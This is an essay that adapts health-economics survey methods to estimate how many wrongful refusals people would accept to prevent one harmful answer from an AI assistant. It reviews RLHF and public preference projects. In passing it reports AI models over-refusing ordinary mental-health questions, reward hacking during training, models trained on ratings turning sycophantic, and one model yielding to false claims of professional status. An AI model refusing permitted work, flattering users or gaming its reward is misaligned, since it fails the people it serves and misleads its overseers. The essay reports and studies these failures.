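# Eliciting public tradeoff weights for AI systems with methods from health economics

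## What a tradeoff weight is and how health economics came to measure it

A tradeoff weight is the number of units of one outcome that people judge equal in value to one unit of another. Health economists have estimated these weights from surveys of the public for about fifty years, mostly to help health services decide which treatments to pay for. The same survey methods could supply weights for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which also trade one good for another.

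The developer of an AI assistant that answers health questions has to set how readily it refuses. A stricter setting prevents some harmful answers but turns away more people who had a good reason to ask. The wording of a question is a poor guide to whether answering it would do harm. *CLINIC* (2025), an evaluation of language models for healthcare, includes instructions for writing test questions that sound alarming but are medically ordinary, such as a request to define the lethal dose of morphine or a question about managing suicidal thoughts. A hospice nurse and a person planning an overdose could type the same sentence about morphine. The assistant makes a wrongful refusal if it turns the nurse away, and it gives a harmful answer if it tells the other person what they need to know to die.

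Both errors turn up in recent systems. For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten of them, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 models refused none. Most of the Opus 5 refusals were to questions about psychiatric medication and to requests phrased as coming from a clinician about a patient. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), by contrast, reports that no model it tested consistently refused risky requests in conversations about eating disorders, and that one model, Qwen, became much more compliant when users falsely claimed to be professionals. Flathers and colleagues explicitly decline to judge which refusal policy is appropriate. Counting refusals cannot settle that, because the answer depends on how bad each error is compared with the other.

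### Every refusal policy implies a weight

The tradeoff weight *w* is the number of wrongful refusals that people judge as bad as one harmful answer. Suppose 1,000 people send the assistant the same message about morphine, and an answer would lead to harm in ten cases. Refusing them all produces 990 wrongful refusals, while answering them all produces ten harmful answers. Refusal is the better policy if *w* is above 99, because ten harmful answers are then worse than 990 wrongful refusals.

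More generally, if *p* is the share of senders for whom an answer would end in harm, the assistant should refuse when *p* × *w* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *w*). Conversely, a developer whose assistant starts refusing at some share *p* has acted as if *w* were (1 − *p*)/*p*, whether or not anyone there stated that weight.

| Share of harmful cases at which refusal starts | Implied weight (wrongful refusals per harmful answer) |
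|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 |

Medicine has used this arithmetic for some time. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, apply it to prostate biopsies, which are unpleasant and can cause infection. A urologist who would biopsy at most ten men to find one aggressive cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, so the weight is 9 and the urologist should biopsy any man whose risk is at least 10%. A colleague willing to do 20 biopsies has a weight of 19 and a threshold of 5%. The same weight can be used to choose between two policies. Among 100 men with a suspicious blood test, a biopsy for everyone finds 25 aggressive cancers and results in 75 unnecessary biopsies. A new marker would cut the unnecessary biopsies to 50 but miss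 three of the cancers. The marker therefore avoids a little over eight unnecessary biopsies per cancer missed, so a urologist with a weight of 9 should ignore it, and one with a weight of 4 should use it.

AI developers already reason in this way, mostly without the numbers. The idea of imagining 1,000 senders comes from Askell and Carlsmith in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They write that some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the help to hurt others. According to the table, those policies imply weights of at least 999 and 999,999. They also write that other tasks would be fine even if most of the people asking had bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large, which implies a weight below 1. A weight therefore applies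 to a specific pair of outcomes, described in enough detail to compare, and no single weight covers all cases of "harm" against "refusal".

Askell and Carlsmith list a few hard constraints that are never weighed against other goals, such as never giving serious help towards weapons capable of mass casualties. No number of wrongful refusals could justify an exception. Most health questions do not come close to breaking these constraints. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges a direct conflict between empowering users and preventing harm in its Model Spec, a published description of intended model behaviour. It handles the conflict by naming categories of request that call for refusal or a safer partial answer. Somebody still has to decide where each category ends, and that decision also implies a weight.

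The conflict may just reflect clumsy models, and better ones may make both errors rarer, but the evidence is mixed. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on refusals of dangerous biology questions, cites OR-Bench, an earlier comparison of 32 models, for a strong correlation between blocking toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found almost no correlation (*r* = −0.03). Some models did well on both. On OR-Bench prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless ones and gave unsafe output on 0.16% of the toxic ones, compared with 11.12% and 0.30% for Llama-3-8B, so choosing between these two models on those error rates doesn't require a weight.

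Choosing between Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B does require a tradeoff weight. DeepSeek wrongly refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe output on 29.71% of toxic ones. If, for illustration, one message in 1,000 were toxic, then over 100,000 messages Llama would wrongly refuse about 10,850 more requests than DeepSeek and give about 29 fewer harmful answers. Llama is then the better choice only for someone whose *w* is above roughly 370, meaning they would accept more than that many wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful answer. Real rates would differ because benchmark prompts are borderline by design, and the two AI judges that Al Hasan and Biswas used often disagreed about which answers were harmful. Differences between models reflect both how well each model distinguishes safe requests from dangerous ones and how strict its developer made it. Improving the first reduces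 both errors. But once a developer has the best model it can build, making that model stricter still causes some wrongful refusals, and the developer has to decide how many are worth it.

The example is simplified, because refusals come in degrees. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, found that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. Survey designers must therefore specify whether "a refusal" means a curt no or a partial answer with a helpline number.

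### Fixed budgets and unlike benefits

Health services met this problem decades earlier because they cannot afford every effective treatment. Skedgel (2013) explains why in *Estimating societal preferences for the allocation of healthcare resources*. Markets for healthcare work badly, partly because people cannot predict when they will fall ill and know less than the doctors selling to them, so most governments pay for at least some care. When prices don't limit demand, somebody has to decide which patients will go without a treatment that would have helped them.

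That decision is hard to make openly when the benefits differ in kind. One drug might add two years to the lives of people with advanced cancer. Another might ease chronic pain for twice as many people without extending anyone's life. The pain drug helps more patients, but the cancer drug adds more years of life, and neither count includes everything that matters.

Health economists answered with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health during that year. Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0, so ten years in a state with a weight of 0.8 come to 8 QALYs. Suppose that, of the two drugs, the cancer drug gives 100 people two extra years each at a weight of 0.5, a gain of 100 QALYs, and the pain drug raises 200 people from 0.7 to 0.8 for ten years, a gain of 200 QALYs. If the drugs cost the same, the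 pain drug does more good by this measure.

To get numbers like the 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, researchers usually start with a standard way of describing health. *Health and happiness research topics*, a review of health metrics and their problems, gives the example of the EQ-5D-3L questionnaire, which rates a person from 1 to 3 on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Three levels on five dimensions make 243 possible health states. An agency then applies a value set, which is a published table that gives each state a weight. The counterpart for the health assistant would be a table that gives each kind of harmful answer a weight, measured in wrongful refusals.

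Researchers normally build value sets from the general public's stated preferences, which they infer from answers to hypothetical questions. Most of the public have never lived in the health states they are valuing. Economists often prefer to infer preferences from real behaviour, but as Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income*, people do not choose their own health in the way they choose a job, so there is often no behaviour to observe. Refusals by AI assistants raise the same problem. People can switch to a different assistant, but their everyday behaviour does not reveal how many strangers they would let an assistant turn away to protect one other stranger.

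Da Costa and colleagues note that what people say in surveys may differ from what they would do (hypothetical bias), and that small details of a survey's design can shift the answers. Some evidence suggests that people also struggle to put their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of conveying preferences to an AI agent, and found that as few as two of a person's choices predicted what they wanted as well as their written instructions did. Ellis and Huang call the written instructions "stated preference". Health economics uses the term more broadly, to include answers to hypothetical choices.

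### Outcomes for oneself and outcomes for others

Two of the standard questions behind QALY weights concern the respondent's own life. In the time trade-off, respondents say how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, ten years in a given health state. Someone who answers eight gives that state a weight of 0.8. In the standard gamble, respondents give the highest risk of death they would accept to avoid ten years in the state, and an answer of 20% also gives a weight of 0.8.

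People who answer such questions take a personal perspective, weighing outcomes for themselves. In a social perspective, respondents weigh outcomes for other people, as a citizen might when thinking about what a public service should do. Someone might accept a 20% risk of death to escape severe pain and still object to a health service that imposed the same gamble on others. The distinction matters for the health assistant because its two errors usually affect different people. A wrongful refusal affects the nurse, while a harmful answer hurts someone else, who may never have used the assistant. A personal weight would measure how many of their own questions people would give up for their own protection, not how many of the nurse's questions they would give up for a stranger's safety.

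Health economists conventionally add up QALYs from personal answers and count each one equally, whoever receives it. Skedgel argues that the value of healthcare to a society can be larger or smaller than that sum, because people also care about who benefits. In Skedgel's surveys, both a representative sample of the Canadian public and a smaller group of decision-makers would sacrifice some total health gain for a distribution they thought fairer. How much they would sacrifice depended partly on how the question was asked, since the two survey methods gave systematically different results.

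An equity weight expresses that concern as a number that multiplies a benefit, depending on who receives it. With an equity weight of 1.5 for severely ill patients, 10 QALYs for them count as much as 15 for everyone else. Equity weights could also apply to an AI model's refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. A developer who thought it worse to concentrate refusals on one group than to spread them across groups could give each of those refusals a weight above 1.

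### Three survey methods and their first trials on AI

Three methods suit the social perspective and can produce weights of the kind a developer would need.

- **Person trade-off.** The survey asks how many people helped in one way equal a given number helped in another. For the health assistant, it would ask how many people wrongly turned away are as bad as one person harmed by an answer, which is *w* itself.
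- **Discrete choice experiment.** Respondents make repeated choices between options that differ on several attributes, such as the rate of wrongful refusals and the rate of harmful answers. Nobody has to name a number, because the researcher estimates the weights statistically from the pattern of choices.
- **Equity-weight survey.** Respondents choose between a larger total benefit and a smaller one that reaches people more equally. Their answers yield an inequality aversion parameter, a number for how much total benefit a person would give up for a more equal distribution, and Slejko, Ricci and colleagues, in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, used an online survey in 2023 to elicit one for the US population.

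Using these methods to set the behaviour of AI systems is still a proposal, and few trials have tested it directly. Developers mostly rely on preference data, which are human judgements of which of two answers is better, and turn them into scores with statistical tools such as the Bradley–Terry model.

One of the few trials is a discrete choice experiment by Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that differed on 11 ethical principles, in medical, financial and educational settings. Privacy, fairness and transparency ranked highest overall, though the order varied with the country and the setting. The largest group of respondents, 47% of the sample, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

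The experiment shows that the method can be used on questions about AI, but it does not provide a refusal weight. Carroll and colleagues deliberately treated respondents as consumers, because they wanted results that would give companies a commercial reason to act. A consumer choosing a product is closer to the personal perspective than to the social one. The 11 principles included avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, which conflict when the assistant decides whether to answer the nurse. But a developer who knows that people value one principle more than another still does not know how many wrongful refusals those people would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

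## What preference data for AI models records today

Developers already collect large numbers of human judgements about AI answers, and AI companies and academics have run public consultations since 2023. Neither source shows how many wrongful refusals people would accept to prevent one harmful answer, so a new survey is needed to find out.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

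A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of documents. Meta's collection for Llama 3 contained more than 15 trillion tokens. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes two further steps that turn this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains it on people's choices between answers.

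In an example from Zeng and colleagues, someone asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline, while the other suggests telling the professor only that you were busy. A rater reads both and picks the better one. The record contains the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reasons.

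The raters are rarely a cross-section of the public. They have often been crowdworkers, tech workers and university students, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026). *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier datasets and found that many depend on a few prolific contributors and include no information about them. The instructions given to raters also vary. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, raters had to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but the training merged all three into a single score.

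That score comes from a reward model, which is a second model that the developer trains to predict what raters will choose. It gives each answer a number, *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the numbers for two answers into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it until its scores make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

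Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each person sees an answer's true score plus some random error and picks whichever answer then looks better. This is the logit model, which is familiar to economists and has long been used to study choices such as how people travel through a city. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also describes the reward model as a binary logit. Discrete choice experiments in health rely on the same family of models, so the obstacle to getting tradeoff weights from preference data is what raters see rather than the statistics.

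The formula itself imposes one limit, because it uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. Rawat shows with a worked example that a developer can infer from choices the gap between two options in the same situation, but not the overall level of their scores. If raters compare two answers about morphine and then two about tax, the developer has no basis for comparing a morphine score with a tax score.

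In the last step, the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model it started as. Without the penalty, training tends to produce odd answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model, a failure known as reward hacking. In theory, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*r*/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

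This step affects how often the assistant refuses. Suppose it originally refuses the morphine question 10% of the time, and the reward model scores a refusal one point above an answer. The ideal trained assistant then refuses 23% of the time with λ at 1, 45% with λ at 0.5, and 86% with λ at 0.25. The raters' choices are the same in all three cases. The developer picks λ for technical reasons, and the raters don't see it.

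Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on the raters' choices without a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a language model makes some of the comparisons, guided by a list of written principles. Rawat points out that these preferences come from the principles and the model that applies them, rather than from a sample of people.

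### Why the choices do not reveal a weight

Even a thoughtful rater's choice between two clear options would leave the weight *w* unknown. If a rater compares a refusal with a full answer to the morphine question and judges purely by the consequences, the better choice depends on *w* and on the share of senders for whom an answer would end in harm, which the rater isn't told. A rater who guesses that this share is one in ten will choose the refusal with any *w* above 9, while a rater who guesses one in 1,000 will choose it only with a *w* above 999. If both choose the refusal, the dataset records the same choice for each.

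Real answers also differ in many ways at once. Suppose that every refusal in a dataset is short, every full answer is long, and raters choose the long answer 73% of the time. The reward model will score the long answer one point higher. That could be because refusing lowers the score by one point and length has no effect, or because length adds one point and refusing has no effect. Raters might even dislike refusals by three points and prefer short answers by two. These explanations fit the data equally well, and a million more comparisons of the same kind would not separate them. The dataset would need to include long refusals and short full answers, so that length and refusal vary independently.

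Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, use existing data to approximate tradeoff weights. They analysed 29,347 answers from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored several answers to the same question from 1 to 100, and estimated how much the score changed with each feature of the text, holding the other features constant. Each figure is for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies between answers.

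| Feature of the answer | Change in rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the question | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Chen and colleagues present these figures only as associations, so dividing 2.14 by 5.56 does not establish that people would accept one more unit of refusal language in return for about 0.4 units more length. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, so the figure for length may partly reflect a preference for information. The figure for refusals covers both justified and unjustified ones, and it was about 1.2 points smaller in conversations on controversial topics. The near-zero figure for cautions does not prove that people are indifferent to safety, because the number of caution phrases had almost no relation to how safe participants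 thought an answer was. Chen and colleagues propose a controlled experiment that varies the features to separate these explanations.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that a choice between two answers does not let people separate what they like from what they think is good for the public. Such a choice therefore also mixes the personal and social perspectives.

Training a model on such choices can teach it traits such as flattery, even if the developer wanted only people's views on helpfulness. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a small Llama model on the PRISM ratings. Two years after the first study, they invited back 530 of the original participants to compare the models without knowing which was which. People preferred the newly trained versions to the standard one. Those versions were also wordier, more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and more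 likely to try to form a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short evaluations even though the long-term effects may be harmful.

### Asking a wider public

Several projects have recruited broader samples and asked about values more directly, but they have made less progress in asking people what they would give up.

In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, for PRISM, one of the first such datasets. The sample included groups of about 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Almost all participants then talked with AI models, from a pool of 21, about subjects they chose. They saw up to four answers to their first message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded how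 strongly people felt, which a choice between two answers cannot do.

Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. Larger and more representative groups chose models that served the whole population better, especially minorities.

Before the conversations, participants had also rated from 0 to 100 how important it was for an AI model to be factual, helpful, safe and so on. These ratings look more like weights, but participants could rate every attribute highly. Chen and colleagues compared seven attributes and report average ratings of 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 81 for safety. Thirty-seven participants gave all seven the same rating. If a participant gives 90 to both helpfulness and safety, we can't tell which they think should give way when the nurse asks about morphine.

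The importance ratings were also an inconsistent predictor of what people later rewarded. Participants who rated an attribute as more important tended to favour models that other people saw as strong on it, but on average they gave no more weight to the text features that Chen and colleagues had designed to measure it. Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked in writing for shorter answers gave length less weight in their later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This is a reason to ask the public about specific outcomes, such as the number of people turned away, rather than abstract values.

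Abstract values also mean different things to different people. PRISM participants wrote two to five sentences of instructions for an imaginary AI model, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the responses by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was by far the most common, at 49%. But some people wanted the model to present every side, some wanted expert consensus with sources, and some wanted facts that others might find unwelcome.

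Respondents disagreed more openly about safety restrictions. About 11% mentioned them, and of those, 65% wanted them, 23% opposed them and the rest had mixed views. One person was frustrated when a model refused to play a transphobic parent so that they could rehearse coming out. Survey designers could use this as a realistic example of a refusal that was wrongful by the user's own account, but it doesn't show how much weight people give to avoiding such refusals. Similarly, more than twice as many respondents asked for truthfulness as for protection from danger (21%), but this doesn't mean that truthfulness is more than twice as valuable. The percentages measure how many people mentioned something unprompted, and a person who cares a great deal about safety might have taken it for granted.

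Other projects have asked people to vote on rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!". Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The second half of the experiment, described in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, was to train a new model to follow the values that the public had expressed.

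The votes showed which rules were popular. But a person can support both a rule that the chatbot should be as helpful as possible and a rule that it should never cause harm. These rules conflict when someone asks about a lethal dose, and support for both is not enough to determine how many wrongful refusals the second rule justifies.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) collected rankings of whole answers from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience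 and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some and deferred or rejected others. Its staff, rather than the public, made the tradeoffs, weighing the proposals against risks that participants had not considered, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges this limit. Participants judged each difference in isolation, so they could favour allowing erotica without facing any question about child safety.

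### Rating the parts of an answer separately

One way to separate the qualities of an answer is to have people rate each quality individually. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, did this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The answers came from a model without safety filters so that participants would see many bad ones.

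The ratings confirm that a single answer can be good in one way and bad in another. Of the answers that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Ali and colleagues also trained models on the toxicity ratings. Using a five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than using a yes-or-no rating, and the way they handled disagreement between raters had an even larger effect.

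These ratings measure how much of each quality an answer has, whereas a tradeoff weight measures how much each quality is worth. Someone who rates an answer as both very helpful and somewhat toxic has not said whether the help makes up for the toxicity. To find out, Ali and colleagues would have had to ask another question, such as whether the participant would want the assistant to give that answer.

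*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's consultation, comes closer. Participants ranked four answers to a prompt and also rated six criteria for a good answer, from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own criteria. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion was to cite evidence from real trials and another was to take a clear side. After cleaning, the dataset held about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

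Participants rated the criteria one at a time and never had to sacrifice one for another, so a criterion rated 8 is not necessarily worth twice as much to them as one rated 4. The criteria also describe the contents of a single answer and leave out how many people it would help or harm.

The scoring adds further assumptions. In the full version of the dataset, Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average contributes 12 points, while one that a single participant writes and rates at 10 contributes 10. A shorter version uses the ratings to choose up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, but then counts them all equally, which discards the information about how much each one matters.

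Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers with 982 people. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, matching it on about three-quarters of the pairs. This is evidence that the criteria capture something people care about, but a score can predict choices between answers without containing a usable weight. For example, length predicts ratings in PRISM but would be a poor basis for a refusal policy.

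Work of this kind is likely to continue. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

### How this data compares with the health methods

Existing preference data can still help in designing a survey on refusals. The PRISM results suggest that the survey should keep the length of answers constant, define words such as "safe" and "truthful", and describe outcomes in concrete terms. To measure the weight itself, the survey has to ask people to give up a stated amount of one outcome for a stated amount of another. The three health methods do this in different ways.

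| | Preference data and public input for AI | Person trade-off | Discrete choice experiment | Equity-weight survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit of choice** | Usually two to four whole answers; sometimes single rules or criteria | Numbers of people helped in two different ways | Options described by a fixed list of attributes | A larger total benefit or a more equal one |
| **Sample** | Crowdworkers, contractors or volunteers; about 1,000 to 1,500 people in the main public projects | Usually the general public, sometimes professionals | Usually the general public or patients | Usually the general public |
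| **Do attributes vary independently?** | No; length, tone and content change together | The researcher fixes both outcomes and varies only the numbers of people | Yes, by design | The researcher sets the total and its distribution separately |
| **Are quantities stated?** | No; at most, people rate strength of feeling on a scale | Yes | Yes, if the levels are numbers, such as a refusal rate | Yes |
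| **Validity checks** | Attention checks, agreement between raters, prediction of new choices | Repeated questions; whether answers to linked questions fit together | Repeated questions; options that are worse in every respect | Repeated questions; changes in wording or format |
| **Aggregation** | One reward model for everyone's choices, or averages and vote counts | Mean or median of individual answers | A statistical model of all the choices, sometimes with separate groups | Mean or median of individual inequality aversion parameters |

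## Choosing who answers, from what standpoint, and about which outcomes

Before writing a question about refusals, researchers must decide whom to recruit, whose position respondents should take and which outcomes to describe. Health economists have found that these decisions can change the answers, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking.

### The respondent's standpoint

*An inquiry into the different perspectives that can be used* (Dolan, Olsen and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes six standpoints and argues that the right one depends on ethical considerations and the policy in question. *Re-Thinking ‘The Different Perspectives That can be Used When Eliciting Preferences’* (Tsuchiya and Watson, 2017) refines the scheme by separating the user who receives a treatment, the payer who bears its cost and the assessor who judges its value. People choosing a treatment for themselves play all three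 roles, while an official choosing for the population is mainly an assessor. Tsuchiya and Watson count 23 possible standpoints after adding several kinds of uncertainty.

When an AI assistant tries to prevent harm, much of the burden falls on the people it wrongly turns away. A survey could ask about that burden in several ways.

| Standpoint | Possible question | Whose outcomes count |
|---|---|---|
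| User | Which assistant would you rather use? | The respondent's |
| Citizen | Which assistant should policy makers choose for this group of people? | Other people's |
| Citizen who is also a user | Which assistant should everyone here use, including you? | Everyone's |
| Unknown position | You will be one of these people, but you don't know which. Which assistant would you want? | The respondent's, with an equal chance of being anyone in the group |
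| Proxy | Which assistant would a hospice nurse prefer? | The nurse's, as the respondent imagines them |

Carroll and colleagues put their respondents in the position of users, but respondents should answer as citizens when judging a rule about whom an assistant may turn away.

The closest comparison of the two standpoints comes from Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues (2025), in *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences*. They ran nearly identical surveys in the United Kingdom, with 1,020 people answering for themselves and 3,009 saying what policy makers should bring about for others. Respondents chose between two lives that differed in health, loneliness, spending money, employment, housing and neighbourhood safety. The weights for health, loneliness and safety did not differ significantly between the surveys, but some of those for employment and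 housing did. People answering for themselves preferred being out of the workforce, for example in retirement, to caring for a sick relative, while people answering as citizens had the opposite preference. Whether a carer's move into retirement counts as an improvement therefore depends on which set of weights is used.

Nobody has run this comparison for refusals, but there is reason to expect a difference, because people's answers from a personal standpoint would partly reflect how often they use the assistant. A nurse might ask it about morphine every week, while someone who never uses it cannot be refused.

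Similar averages can also hide large individual changes. Lipman, Reckers-Droog and colleagues (2021), in *Self vs. other, child vs. adult*, asked 205 students to value health states for themselves, for someone their own age, for themselves as a 10-year-old and for another 10-year-old. The average differences were mostly small, but 19% of students rated the worst state as better than being dead from one standpoint and worse than being dead from another.

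In *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations*, Pangestu, Roudijk and colleagues (2025) had 200 Hungarian adults value the same health states for themselves and for a child. The average difference was close to zero, but in about a fifth of the pairs the two QALY weights differed by roughly 0.3 or more. Respondents gave higher values for the child among states they considered better than death, and lower values among states they considered worse. Some of that pattern may be an artefact, because Pangestu and colleagues used the child values to sort states into better or worse than death, and random error in those values would shift the results in the same directions.

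Researchers also have to specify whether respondents are among the people affected. *Willingness to pay for health gains* (2022) cites an earlier study in which respondents' valuations of one QALY ranged from €52,000 to €83,000, depending on whether the question included the respondents themselves.

People told to think as citizens may still think about themselves. When Wickramasekera and colleagues tested a draft of their citizen survey on six people, some talked about their own retirement or illness, so the researchers added reminders before each choice. The final version was still harder than the personal one, with 15% of respondents unsure of their answers, compared with 9%. In the focus groups reported in *Valuing child and adolescent health* (2021), participants asked to think about "another adult" often pictured an older relative, particularly one who had been ill. A refusal survey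 should therefore describe the people whom the assistant turns away or harms, rather than just call them "other users".

### Choosing without knowing one's own position

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people could choose fair rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in society. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a hospital with one ventilator left and two patients, one older and one younger. Some participants first considered what they would want if they were equally likely to be either patient. In studies of 414 and 1,276 people, this exercise increased support for saving the younger patient, who had more years left to live. It also reversed older participants' tendency to oppose that choice.

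*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people choose different rules for an AI assistant when they don't yet know their own position in a group. In five studies, 2,508 people played a game in which they harvested trees from better or worse positions, and chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or maximise the group's total harvest. In four of them, people who chose before learning their position were more likely to favour the worst-off.

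The veil thus moved people towards the greatest total benefit in one setting and away from it in the other. It can reduce self-interest, but it does not determine which principle people adopt instead. How the rules are described may also matter. In their fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect of the veil, although their first study had found one with a sample of about the same size.

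If ten of the 1,000 people who ask about morphine would themselves be harmed by the answer, respondents behind the veil would face a 99% chance of being wrongly refused under one policy and a 1% chance of harm under the other. That resembles a gamble, so their answers could reflect how they feel about risk as well as what they think is fair. In Weidinger and colleagues' first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while references to fairness explained 51%. However, the stakes in that study were trees in a game, not death.

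Researchers can keep some of this uncertainty out of the citizen version. Tsuchiya and Watson point out that a 5% rate of illness among 1,000 people could mean that exactly 50 will fall ill, that each person has a separate 5% chance, or that all 1,000 have a 5% chance of falling ill together. People who dislike collective risk may judge these cases differently even though the expected number is always 50. The last case matters for AI because many people use copies of the same model, so one flaw could affect them all at once. The main refusal survey should state exact numbers and leave catastrophic flaws to a separate question.

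A sensible design would have the main sample answer from the citizen's standpoint and randomly assign a smaller group to answer from behind a veil of ignorance. If the two groups gave similar weights, the choice of standpoint would matter less.

### Whom to recruit

Health researchers have long disagreed about whether to ask patients or the public. According to *Whom should we ask?* (2020), a systematic review of the arguments, patients are better informed about illness, while the public pays for healthcare and might need it in future. The payment argument is weaker for a commercial assistant, which taxpayers may not fund. The argument about future need still applies, since almost anyone could one day be wrongly refused or hurt because of an answer given to someone else.

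A survey of users alone would leave out strangers whom the assistant's answers might harm. Surveying only one country's residents would leave out everyone else who uses the same model, and Carroll and colleagues found that priorities varied between countries. Asking only the people most affected, such as palliative care nurses and overdose survivors, would draw on experience that most citizens lack but give the rest of the public no say. A developer could recruit a representative sample of adults, including non-users, in each country where the assistant operates. Because a national sample of 1,000 might include no palliative care nurses, the developer could also recruit additional people from the most affected groups and report their answers separately.

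The choice of whom to recruit can change the result. Kolasa and Lewandowski (2015), in *Does it matter whose opinion we seek*, asked 52 older Polish adults and 45 students whether treating a larger number of less severely ill patients could make up for not treating ten sicker ones. Thirty-three of the older adults and five of the students insisted on equal numbers. The students were all from a university pharmacy department, so their training may explain some of the gap, and neither group was a representative sample.

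Commercial online panels are quick and cheap, but they miss some people. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, found that their American panel was younger, richer and more educated than the population. They corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, defined by age, gender, race, education and income. Such weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. People who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with AI, for example, so researchers running a refusal survey should measure how often respondents use it. They should also recruit some people by post or in person to reach those who are never online.

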